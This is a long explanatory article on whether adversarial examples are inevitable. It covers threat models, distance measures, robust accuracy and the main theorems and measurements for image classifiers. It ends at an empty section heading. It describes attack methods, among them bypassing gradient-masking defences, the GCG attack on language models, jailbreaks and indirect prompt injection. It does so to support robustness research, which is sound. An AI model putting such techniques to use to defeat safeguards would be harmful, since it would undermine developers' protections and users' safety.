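# Can claims that adversarial vulnerability is inevitable be tested? Threat models, shifting criteria and forecasts

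## What must be specified before a claim of vulnerability can be true or false?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model fail. The best-known kind is a photograph altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make an image classifier (a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list) mislabel it. Two groups published early demonstrations in 2013. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that the classifier AlexNet labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a label of their choosing. They got AlexNet to label a set of unrelated pictures "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The search succeeded on every picture they tried, in every network they studied, and a substantial fraction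 of the altered pictures also fooled networks trained separately.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) approached the problem from computer security in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013. They altered a handwritten "3" until a simple classifier labelled it a "7". They also got malicious PDF files past malware detectors by adding harmless keywords. Five to ten additions were nearly always enough to evade the simplest detector.

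Many researchers have since concluded that models will always be open to attacks like these. As it stands, that claim is too vague to be true or false, as an experiment by Szegedy and colleagues shows. They covered handwritten digits in random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. It got none right when the changes were about one-sixteenth that size but chosen by a search against the same classifier. Whether the classifier is vulnerable to small changes therefore depends on whether the changes are random or chosen to fool it.

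### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, what they may do, what resources they have, and what counts as success. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argued in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that researchers should write one down so that their claims can be falsified. Without a threat model, either no experiment can contradict the claim that a defence works, or almost any experiment can. Pessimistic claims about robustness have the same problem, because believers can always imagine a stronger attacker and sceptics can always imagine a weaker one.

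The *perturbation set* contains the inputs that the attacker may submit. For images it is usually everything within a small distance of a starting picture. Other tasks bring their own limits. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF file but can hardly remove any without corrupting it, so Biggio and colleagues permitted additions only, up to a fixed number. (Justin Gilmer and colleagues drew up a fuller list of real attackers' constraints in 2018.)

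Attackers differ in their *knowledge* of the system. A white-box attacker knows all of it, including the model's internal parameters. A black-box attacker can do little except submit inputs and read the outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts a range of "gray-box" cases in between. Limiting what attackers know protects a model less than one might hope. In one of Biggio and colleagues' tests, the attacker knew the type of detector but not the trained detector itself. This attacker gathered 100 sample files, had the target label them, trained an imitation on the answers and attacked the imitation. The resulting files evaded the real detector almost as often as those of an attacker with full knowledge. Security researchers therefore tend to follow Kerckhoffs's principle,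 from 1883, which is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and to keep secret only something like a key, which the defender can replace if it leaks.

The *attack budget* limits the attacker's effort, in queries, hours, computation or money, and can by itself determine whether an attack succeeds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG, an automated attack on language models, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to build one short string of text. An attacker limited to 1,000 queries cannot run it in that form. Nasr and colleagues gave their own attackers a large budget because they wanted to know whether defences work at all, not how much effort it takes to break them.

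The *success criterion* is the rule for judging whether an attack has worked. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a label the attacker chose in advance, which is harder. An untargeted attack can succeed without causing an error that matters. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, few people would care if a classifier mistook a German shepherd for a Doberman. The owner of a malware detector cares mostly about one error, a malicious file classified as harmless.

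### Distance, and what 8/255 means

Take a grey picture of three pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and an altered copy:

$$x=(0.50,\ 0.20,\ 0.80)\qquad x'=(0.50,\ 0.23,\ 0.76)$$

The pixels have changed by 0, 0.03 and 0.04. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three usual ways to turn such changes into one number:

- $L_0$ counts the pixels that changed. Here it is 2.
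- $L_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance: $\sqrt{0^2+0.03^2+0.04^2}=0.05$.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel, here 0.04.

If we instead change only the first pixel of $x$, from 0.50 to 0.90, $L_0$ falls to 1, while $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ both rise to 0.40. The measure therefore determines which copy is closer to the original. Carlini and Wagner wrote that none of the three matches human perception perfectly, and they did not judge which is best.

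An $L_p$ ball is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of a starting input, where $p$ specifies how distance is measured. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended classifiers, uses a ball that has become a standard test, with an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255 for the small pictures in the CIFAR-10 collection. Computers usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower any or all of the values by up to eight steps, or about 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale. (The copy $x'$ above, with its change of 0.04, falls just outside.) A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, counting three colours per pixel, and each has up to 17 possible settings, so the ball can hold about $10^{3780}$ different pictures. For ImageNet, the limit is 4/255.

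Croce and colleagues limit image changes to sizes that should leave the correct label unchanged. They call robustness within these limits necessary but not sufficient, since a model that has it may still fail when someone shifts the colours. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that changes of 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because even simple detection programs spot the altered pictures almost every time. Both objections seem fair, but they concern what the limit is useful for. Its definition is precise, which is why so much of the research uses it.

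### Robust accuracy and the order of moves

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. In the exact version, for a classifier $f$, test pictures $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with correct labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and a set $\Delta$ of permitted changes,

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for every }\ \delta\in\Delta\big].$$

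The bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the model is counted as failing on a picture if even one permitted change causes an error.

The words "for every" make this quantity very hard to compute. Random sampling is inadequate because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion. Researchers instead run attacks and count the inputs that are still classified correctly. Suppose a classifier labels 920 of 1,000 pictures correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 250 of those. Its robust accuracy is then at most 67%, and a better attack may lower this upper bound. For some models, a mathematical certificate also gives a lower bound, though often one far below the true value.

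A defence may score well only because someone ran the wrong attack. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence, after the defender has fixed its details. Most attacks on images follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the model's error fastest. Some defences stall the standard attack by passing the picture through a filter that has no usable gradient. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) got around this by running the filter normally when computing the model's answer and treating it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. This worked because the filter barely alters the picture. With this and related techniques, they completely broke six of the nine defences they examined and partly broke a seventh. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini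 and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen newer defences whose inventors had tried adaptive attacks themselves. The paper concludes that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs an attack tuned to it.

So the defender moves first and the attacker responds. "For every defence there is an attack that beats it" is a much weaker claim than "there is one attack that beats every defence", and a test that replays a fixed list of old attacks can test only the stronger claim. The order also makes the burdens of proof unequal. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker has to demonstrate only one successful attack, while a defender has to show that none exists.

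### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Attackers of language models seldom have to keep their input close to a given original. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give help that its developer trained it to refuse or used filters to block. The user is the attacker, and the attack defeats the developer's intentions.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. The user is the victim here, and the attack may leak a file or send a message in the user's name. NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection, to distinguish it from the direct kind, in which the user types the overriding instructions.

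### A form for the claim

With these parts in hand, a claim of inevitable vulnerability can take a form that somebody could check:

> For every model of class F that meets usefulness requirement U, an attacker with knowledge K, perturbation set A and budget B meets criterion S at a rate of at least r by date T.

U excludes models that resist attack only because they are useless. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything never changes its answer under attack, and a language model that refuses every request is immune to jailbreaks. Carlini and colleagues ask for accuracy on ordinary inputs alongside every robustness result for much the same reason. The rate r needs a stated denominator, which might be test pictures, attempts or forbidden requests. Because the claim covers every model in F, one useful model that holds out refutes it, but no number of broken models proves it for models that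 nobody has built yet. It is hard to establish that a model holds out, since the next attack might work. The claim therefore needs a date, without which someone who claims vulnerability is inevitable can always ask for more time.

An invented example shows how much the truth of a claim depends on what the letters stand for. A fruit wholesaler has a classifier that names the fruit in a photograph, and it gets 95% of 1,000 test photographs right. F contains only this model, and U requires 90% accuracy on ordinary photographs. The attacker sees only the labels the classifier returns. The claim is that the attack will succeed on at least half of the photographs by the end of the year, when the wholesaler counts the results.

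| Change to the claim | Perturbation set A ($L_\infty$) | Budget B (queries per photograph) | Criterion S | Successes in 1,000 | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4/255 | 1,000 | a wrong label named in advance | 180 | false |
| A only | 16/255 | 1,000 | a wrong label named in advance | 710 | true |
| B only | 4/255 | 100,000 | a wrong label named in advance | 560 | true |
| S only | 4/255 | 1,000 | any wrong label | 640 | true |

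The classifier is the same in all four rows. Lowering r would also make the claim true. At a threshold of 1%, the top row is already true, and people who call a model "vulnerable" often mean no more than that. The claim becomes trivial if distortion is unlimited. Athalye and colleagues note that any classifier should then have a robustness of 0%, since the attacker can replace the apple with a pear.

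Proving the second row does not refute a wholesaler who promised safety only within 4/255. Carlini and colleagues hold that if a defence is claimed to be robust up to an $L_2$ distance of 1.5, examples built under a different distance measure may be useful research but do not break it.

### Three readings of "inevitable"

Even with the letters filled in, people mean different things by "vulnerable". Some mean that a bad input *exists*. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses this sense, defining its subject as inputs that lie very close to an ordinary one but get the wrong output. A claim of this kind doesn't depend on the budget B, because nobody has to find the input.

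Others mean that an attacker can *find* a bad input with feasible effort. Cryptographers routinely distinguish this from whether one exists. A message encrypted with a 128-bit key can certainly be opened by some key, but it is safe because nobody can search through $2^{128}$ candidates. Nasr and colleagues allow that a model could in principle be safe in the same way, but they would not count a defence as safe if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. In 2013, image classifiers turned out to have little protection of this kind. Szegedy and colleagues described the bad inputs as rare pockets that random sampling would almost never hit, but their optimiser found them.

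The remaining reading is that finding the input does *harm*. This changes S from a wrong output to some damage in the world, which is especially hard to define for language models. It also makes the claim depend on facts about attackers that no experiment on the model can establish. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) treats risk as the probability of an attack times its cost, and asks when a company should accept a less accurate model in exchange for robustness. If $A$ now stands for the ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ for the share of inputs that are attacks and $z$ for the accuracy lost, and if all errors cost the same, the break-even point is $z=Ap$. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model must reach 94.05% to be worth having, even if every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. Raff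 and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build a robust model.

As the paper acknowledges, the result depends heavily on giving errors caused by an attacker the same weight as ordinary errors. If an attacker-caused error counts ten times as much as an ordinary one, the same equation lets the robust model's accuracy fall to about 86.3%.

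## What do the theorems about inevitable adversarial examples prove?

In 2018 several groups proved theorems about every possible classifier, including ones nobody has built. In the form given above, F contains every function from pictures to labels. The theorems concern whether a bad input exists, so they don't involve the attacker's knowledge K or budget B. They rely instead on an assumption about how the data are spread out, and their conclusions depend most on that assumption.

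The best-known of these results is in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018). The paper starts with data on a sphere, where the geometry is simplest, and later extends the same argument to real pictures, which don't lie on a sphere.

### A short step from half the sphere

On the surface of a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, each point is a list of $n$ numbers whose squares add up to 1. We measure distance along the surface. The *$\epsilon$-expansion* of a set is the set plus every point within distance $\epsilon$ of it.

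Suppose a classifier labels some region of the sphere "cat", and let $A$ be everything outside that region. An attacker who can move a picture in the cat region by up to $\epsilon$ can change its label exactly when the picture lies in the $\epsilon$-expansion of $A$. Pictures outside the expansion are safe, so we need to know how much of the cat region lies outside it.

The isoperimetric inequality, an old theorem, implies that if $A$ covers at least half the sphere, its expansion is at least as large as that of an exact half sphere. So a defender cannot draw a boundary that leaves more safe area than a straight cut through the middle.

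In three dimensions, expanding half of a unit sphere by 0.1 adds a narrow band beyond the equator, about 5% of the surface, and leaves most of the other half uncovered. In 1,000 dimensions, the half expanded by the same distance covers more than 99.5% of the sphere. The squares of a point's 1,000 coordinates must add up to 1, so any one coordinate is usually only about 0.03 away from zero. Almost the whole surface therefore lies close to the equator, wherever we draw it.

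Theorem 1 turns this into a statement about data. Pick a class $c$ whose label the classifier gives to no more than half the sphere, and draw a random picture from that class. With probability at least

$$1 - V_c\,\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\;\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{n-1}{2}\,\epsilon^2\right),$$

either the classifier already mislabels the picture, or some point within $\epsilon$ of it gets a different label. The factor $V_c$ is the peak density of the class divided by the density of evenly spread data, so it equals 1 if the class covers the sphere evenly. It enters at the last step of the proof. The safe region has a tiny area, but a class could pile up inside it, and $V_c$ limits how much of the class can do so.

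With $n=1000$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the exponential is about 0.0068, and multiplying by $\sqrt{\pi/8}\approx0.627$ gives 0.0042.

| Peak density $V_c$ | Guaranteed share misclassified or open to attack |
|---|---|
| 1 (evenly spread) | 99.6% |
| 100 | 58% |
| 236 or more | nothing |

For comparison, two random points on this sphere are usually about 1.57 apart along the surface, so 0.1 really is a short step.

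A peak density of 236 is mild in 1,000 dimensions, because a round cap that holds 1/236 of the sphere still reaches to within about 0.083 of the equator. The gap is also more than slack in the formula. If the class sits inside a cap that holds about 1/1,300 of the sphere, and the classifier gives its label to the whole half sphere around that cap, then every picture in the class is at least 0.1 from the boundary and no attack of that size works. Whether adversarial examples are inevitable for this class therefore depends on a fairly modest amount of clustering.

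### From the sphere to pictures

A picture with $n$ brightness values between 0 and 1 is a point in an $n$-dimensional cube. For the small colour pictures in CIFAR-10, $n$ is 3,072. Shafahi and colleagues repeat the argument there with volume in place of area and with $U_c$, the peak density of the class, in place of $V_c$. Evenly spread data again have a peak density of 1. For $L_2$ distance, the printed formula (equation 5 of the paper) puts the share that is misclassified or open to attack at no less than

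$$1-\frac{U_c\,e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

For evenly spread data at $\epsilon=1$, the formula gives 99.97%. However, it contains a slip, because the inequality behind it supports only $e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}$, without the 2. Applying that inequality directly gives about 99.4%, so nearly every point is still vulnerable. An $L_2$ distance of 1 is not large, since changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 moves an input 1.74.

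But the theorem guarantees nothing at the standard $L_\infty$ limit of $\epsilon=8/255$. The term after the minus sign is about 5, so the lower bound on the probability is about $-4$. Correcting the slip doesn't change this. Shafahi and colleagues note that some sets nearly match their $L_\infty$ bound, so a better proof could not improve it much.

A classifier could look at a single pixel and answer "cat" if it is darker than mid-grey. An $L_\infty$ attacker who can move that pixel by 8/255 changes the label only if the pixel was within 8/255 of mid-grey. The images labelled "cat" fill half the cube of possible images, and expanding that half by 8/255 raises its share of the volume from 50% to 53.1%, almost exactly what the underlying inequality gives. This classifier is useless, but the theorem must cover it too because it doesn't require classifiers to be useful.

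A tighter version helps when the classifier gives the class only a small fraction $f_c$ of the cube. Write $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. The guarantee becomes

$$1-U_c\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\alpha+\sqrt{2\pi}\,\epsilon\right)\right],\qquad \alpha=\Phi^{-1}(1-f_c).$$

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the classifier assigns at least one of them no more than a thousandth of the cube. With $f_c=0.001$, evenly spread data and the usual ImageNet limit of $\epsilon=4/255$, the guarantee is 99.91%. Setting $\epsilon$ to zero still gives 99.90%, so the attack adds only about a hundredth of a percentage point. If a class covers the whole cube evenly and the classifier recognises it in only a thousandth of the cube, the classifier is wrong on 99.9% of that class with no attacker present.

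A fairer calculation assumes that the class is spread evenly over exactly the thousandth of the cube that the classifier assigns to it. The classifier is then perfect on ordinary inputs, $U_c$ is 1,000, and the theorem guarantees that an attacker can change the label of about 12% of the class. This is a meaningful guarantee at a realistic distance, but real pictures fill far less than a thousandth of the cube. If each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 values were confined to just half its range, the class would occupy about $10^{-925}$ of the cube. Against a classifier that assigns half the cube to this class, the theorem would guarantee nothing until the attacker could move a picture an $L_2$ distance of about 26, equivalent to changing every value by nearly half the distance from black to white. Real photographs are even more constrained, because neighbouring pixels tend to match.

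### Is the number of pixels to blame?

Larger pictures are not necessarily harder to defend, even though $n$ appears in the sphere formula. Shafahi and colleagues show this by replacing each pixel in MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, with a $b\times b$ block of identical pixels. Their Theorem 5 shows that if every classifier for the original digits is vulnerable to $L_2$ changes of size $\epsilon$ on some share of pictures, then every classifier for the enlarged digits is vulnerable to changes of size $b\epsilon$ on the same share, and the reverse also holds.

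The proof relies on resizing the pictures. A good classifier for large digits also works on small ones if they are enlarged first, and a good classifier for small digits works on large ones if they are shrunk first. Enlarging multiplies the lengths of both the perturbation and the picture by $b$, so the perturbation is no larger relative to the picture and the attacker gains nothing.

Networks with ordinary training did become easier to fool as the digits grew. The group then tried adversarial training, which teaches the network the right labels for attacked versions of the training pictures. With it, the distances scaled as the theorem predicts, so the earlier weakness came from the training. Networks were far easier to fool on CIFAR-10 than on digits enlarged to 56 by 56, though both have nearly the same number of values per picture (3,072 and 3,136). The paper attributes at least part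 of this difference to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 pictures, which would lower their peak density.

Shafahi and colleagues also list ways out of their own theorems:

- The data may have an enormous peak density, or an infinite one if pictures lie on a thin surface inside the cube. The paper answers that adding a little random noise to each picture gives the surface some thickness. That makes the density finite, but it can easily remain far too high for the guarantee to mean anything.
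- The classifier may answer "I don't know" for most of the cube. An attacker can then still push pictures into that region, which spoils the classifier's performance without producing a wrong label.
- The defender may compress pictures to fewer dimensions first, if this neither loses accuracy nor raises the density.
- Bad inputs may exist but be too hard to compute.

"Are adversarial examples inevitable?" calls the question in its title "ill-posed". Every classification problem has some limit on robustness that no classifier can beat, but the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the distance measure, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images. The paper adds that for complex images the limits may be far worse than intuition suggests. People who cite it as proof that adversarial examples are inevitable leave out most of this.

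### Pictures from a smooth generator

Peak density is of no use if pictures lie on a thin surface. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) avoids using it by assuming that a generator produces the pictures. The generator turns a list $z$ of $d$ random numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution, into a picture. The list can be much shorter than the picture, with $d=100$ for instance. The generator must be smooth, meaning that moving $z$ by some distance moves the picture by at most $L$ times that distance.

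Under these conditions, if no label covers more than half of the pictures, the probability that a change of size $\eta$ or less can alter the label is at least

$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}.$$

For $\eta=2L$ this is 83%. Whether a change of size $2L$ is small depends on $d$. Suppose we scale pictures to have the same average length as $z$, which is about $\sqrt d$. With $L=1$, the attacker then needs to change a picture by about a fifth of its length when $d=100$, and by about a fiftieth when $d=10{,}000$. The generator could also have produced the altered picture, so the defender cannot dismiss it as unnatural.

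Szegedy and colleagues observed that attacks carry over between models, and the same reasoning explains why. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share $\delta$ of the pictures, the bound on the probability that a single change fools both is only $2\delta$ lower than the bound above.

Fawzi and colleagues trained a generator on CIFAR-10, estimated its smoothness and used that to calculate a ceiling on any classifier's robustness. For a quarter of the pictures, a change of 10% of the picture's length as a vector is enough to fool any classifier. In their tests, a change of only about 0.02% fooled an ordinary network, and about 0.2% fooled an adversarially trained one, which is still 50 times below the ceiling. A ceiling that high cannot explain why existing classifiers fail. Fawzi and colleagues treat it as a baseline for measuring progress and acknowledge that their smoothness estimate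 may make it too high.

### Does the argument apply to people?

A theorem about every classifier also applies to human vision, yet people do not seem to mistake one object for another after a small change to a picture. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision does withstand small changes, then no smooth generator with a very long $z$ can describe natural pictures.

The theorem in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) needs no assumption about natural pictures, because it counts every possible arrangement of pixel values equally. It applies to each class that contains no more than half of all possible images, which excludes at most one class. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, it implies that 99% of the images in such a class can be moved into another class by changing at most 92 of the 3,072 values in each. At 224 by 224 pixels,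 the figure is about 630 of 150,528, or 0.4%. The bound is close to the best possible, because a classifier that only checks whether an image's total brightness is above average comes within a constant factor of it.

For the human case, they imagine a person in a room who labels whatever appears on a screen and leaves static unlabelled. Labelled images then make up less than half of all images, so a small change can turn most of them into something the person would not label. They illustrate this with a line drawing of a parachute, which covers few pixels but adds a visible parachute to a photograph or to random static.

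The mathematics is sound, but the example shows that a change it counts as "small" can be easy to see. Everyone can see the parachute, and a classifier should change its answer when one appears. The proof also counts all images equally, which gives photographs almost no weight. Nearly all possible images are static, and presumably most of the labelled ones are static with something faintly visible in it. The proof therefore establishes the title's claim for the set of all images, but not for the photographs people use.

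### Errors that nobody has eliminated

The theorems so far do not depend on the classifier's accuracy. Another group of results starts from the classifier's ordinary mistakes and shows that, in high dimensions, nearly every input lies close to a misclassified one, even when mistakes are rare.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (first titled *Adversarial Spheres*), built a toy problem where they knew the right answer everywhere. Points lie evenly on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere a point is on. If it gets a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

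$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n}.$$

In 500 dimensions, a 1% error rate puts the nearest error about 0.10 away on average. Cutting the error rate to one in a million only doubles the distance, to 0.21. A network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million others. An attack still found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The attack searched only the sphere itself, so the points it found were genuine members of the class.

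Unlike the earlier results, this one allows a classifier to avoid adversarial examples by making no errors, and Gilmer and colleagues found such a classifier. They used a simpler network that squares its inputs and can represent the boundary exactly. After training on the same 50 million points, it made no errors anywhere, which they could check from its 500 coefficients. When trained on only a million points, it again passed every random test, but more than half of its coefficients were wrong and adversarial examples existed. Whether the model was vulnerable therefore depended on the amount of data and the choice of network.

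Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, brought the idea to real pictures. They take one photograph and add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value. If a model mislabels a share $\mu<\tfrac12$ of the noisy copies, then half of the noisy copies lie within

$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

of an error in $L_2$ distance. This holds for every model, because the noise has a known distribution and nobody needs to guess how photographs are spread out. With $\sigma=0.1$ and a 1% error rate, the distance is about 0.23. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, noise of this strength moves a picture by about 5.5, more than 20 times as far. The errors that random noise rarely hits are therefore very close for someone who knows the direction.

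The theorem applies to noisy copies of a photograph. For the clean photograph, the formula is exact only if the model is linear, meaning that a flat boundary separates the two answers. Ford and colleagues therefore measured the distance from each clean picture to the nearest error, for ordinary and specially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and most pictures fell close to the linear prediction. An adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception, as it resisted small changes without getting better at noisy digits. They also tested several defences that Athalye and colleagues had broken and found that none improved accuracy in noise, so testing them in noise would have been an easy way to spot a problem.

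The formula shows how hard it would be to escape vulnerability through accuracy alone. To raise the median distance from 0.23 to 1 at the same noise level, a model would have to mislabel fewer than one noisy copy in $10^{23}$. Real models are far less accurate. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of $\sigma=0.15$ correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images. This theorem applies more directly to actual networks than the others here because it takes their measured error rate as its input. But it derives vulnerability from errors on noisy images, and doesn't settle whether a better model could avoid those errors.

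### Do real pictures meet the assumptions?

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tried to measure how much vulnerability the geometry of real datasets forces on a classifier. They started from a general form of the results above. Suppose a classifier gets at least 5% of pictures wrong. Those pictures form a region, and every picture within $\epsilon$ of it is open to attack. If every region that holds 5% of pictures has a very large share of all pictures within $\epsilon$ of it, then every classifier with at least that error rate is vulnerable. If some such region has few other pictures within $\epsilon$ of it, geometry does not force this vulnerability.

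They searched for such regions among simple shapes. On CIFAR-10, they found one that held 5.9% of the test pictures, or 18.1% when expanded to include every picture within 8/255 of it. They then looked for a region similar in size to the ordinary error rate of a leading adversarially trained model, which failed on 12.7% of pictures normally and 53.0% under attack. The region they found grew from 14.2% to 29.2%. On MNIST, the model failed on 10.7% of pictures under attack, already near the 8.3% limit they found.

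Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched among regions with one flat boundary and did much better. Their CIFAR-10 region grew only from 5.2% to 6.3%. To check the method, they ran it on artificial normally distributed data and got 84.18%, where theory gives 84.13%. So at the standard limit, the geometry of CIFAR-10 permits a classifier with about 5% ordinary errors and almost 94% robust accuracy.

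The argument shows that such a classifier could exist but gives no way to obtain it. The classifier is correct everywhere outside the chosen region, so writing it down would require already knowing every correct answer. Both groups point out that learning it may be much harder, or impossible. The argument also leaves the choice of error region very open, whereas real models make their mistakes in particular places. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) addresses this using CIFAR-10 labels that record how much people disagree about each picture. It narrows the search by favouring error regions that people also find ambiguous, which can only lower the estimated ceiling on robustness, and argues that the resulting estimate is more accurate.

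In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) asked the simpler question of whether pictures from different classes ever come close to each other. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training pictures with different labels are 0.212 apart in $L_\infty$ distance, while the standard attack moves a picture by 0.031. MNIST and a reduced version of ImageNet also have wide gaps. So does SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, after a few duplicates and very noisy pictures are removed.

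If every two classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust up to distance $r$. An attacker who moves a cat picture by less than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from the cats and more than $r$ from every other class, so the classifier still labels it "cat". For CIFAR-10, $r$ would be about 0.106, or 27/255.

This proof also assumes knowledge that nobody has, since finding "the nearest class" requires comparing a picture with all possible cats, not just those in the training set. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cover samples and do not guarantee perfect results on the full distribution. Separation in $L_\infty$ is also a rather weak property. Two pictures count as 0.2 apart if just one of their 3,072 values differs by that much, which is nearly always true of unrelated photographs. Still, the finding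 weakens one argument for inevitability, that classes overlap or touch at these distances. Yang and colleagues blame current training methods, whose robustness on training pictures carries over poorly to new ones.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, explain how both sets of theorems can be true. Their first result is that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all of its pictures in a tiny volume. A thin outer layer of a high-dimensional shape contains almost all of its volume, and pictures that are safe from attack have to lie in the small volume inside that layer. For example, shrinking a ball in 3,072 dimensions by a tenth of its radius leaves about $10^{-141}$ of its volume.

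Packing alone is not enough, because two classes could crowd into the same place. The second result adds that each class must have its own small region, with little of any class lying near another's. A robust classifier then exists. (The word "concentration" causes confusion here. For Mahloujifar and colleagues a concentrated space is one where every sizeable region lies near almost everything, which is bad for the defender. For Pal and colleagues it means that the data sit in a small volume, which is good.)

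They give an example on the sphere that Shafahi and colleagues used. One class lies within 0.1 of a pole, concentrated so tightly around it that its peak density is infinite. The other is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. Because of the infinite peak, Theorem 1 guarantees nothing here, and a flat cut between the classes gives a robust classifier. In 1,000 dimensions, more than 99.9% of the second class lies at least 1.47 from the pole. A flat boundary 0.8 from the pole protects the whole first class against moves of up to 0.7, and nearly all of the second against moves of up to 0.67.

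Pal and colleagues argue that natural pictures probably resemble this case, since people classify them robustly. This inference depends on people being robust, which Dai and Gifford dispute for changes that are small but visible. Like the other replies, the theorem proves that a robust classifier exists but does not give a general way to train one.

The disagreement is therefore now about learning rather than geometry. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, the 2026 paper mentioned earlier, covers most networks of one common design, not every function that could label a picture. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that work on new data, and emphasizes how much training data they need. A shortage of data would make the vulnerability *contingent*, meaning that it results from present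 data, training or design. It would be *inherent* only if every useful model had it. No theorem here establishes inherent vulnerability to small pixel changes in standard pictures, because none combines a realistic description of the pictures with a guarantee that is strong at the usual distances. The measurements suggest that the vulnerability is contingent, but the question will remain open until someone trains a model that reaches the permitted level.

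The table sets out what each theorem needs. The last two rows are the positive results.

| Theorem | Data | Distance | Errors and labels | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues, sphere | On a sphere, with limited peak density | Along the surface | Label covers at most half the sphere; ordinary errors count | Most of the class is misclassified or open to attack |
| Shafahi and colleagues, cube | In a cube, with limited peak density | $L_p$; generally empty for $L_\infty$ at 8/255 | Label covers at most half the cube; ordinary errors count | The same |
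| Fawzi and colleagues | From a smooth generator with normal inputs | Any norm | No label covers more than half the pictures; correct labels play no part | A change of about $2L$ alters most labels |
| Dai and Gifford | All possible images, counted equally | Any $L_p$ | Class holds at most half of all images; correct labels play no part | Changing a small share of the values alters most labels |
| Gilmer and colleagues | Even on two concentric spheres | $L_2$ | Error rate above zero | Errors lie near most points |
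| Ford and colleagues | One picture plus normal noise | $L_2$ | Error rate in noise above zero | Errors lie near half of the noisy copies |
| Yang and colleagues | Classes at least $2r$ apart | Any | None needed | A perfect classifier, robust up to $r$, exists |
| Pal and colleagues | Each class in its own small region | $L_2$ | A small error rate allowed | A robust classifier exists |

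## How robust are image classifiers to small pixel changes?

The geometry of CIFAR-10 would allow a classifier to reach almost 94% robust accuracy against changes of up to 8/255. The best networks reach about 74% or 75%, up from 44% in 2017. In the form given above for the claim, A is the $L_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255, the attacker knows everything about the network, and any wrong label counts as success. Researchers have kept to this threat model for nine years, so its scores are the best evidence of how far deliberate effort can reduce vulnerability.

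### Training on attacked pictures

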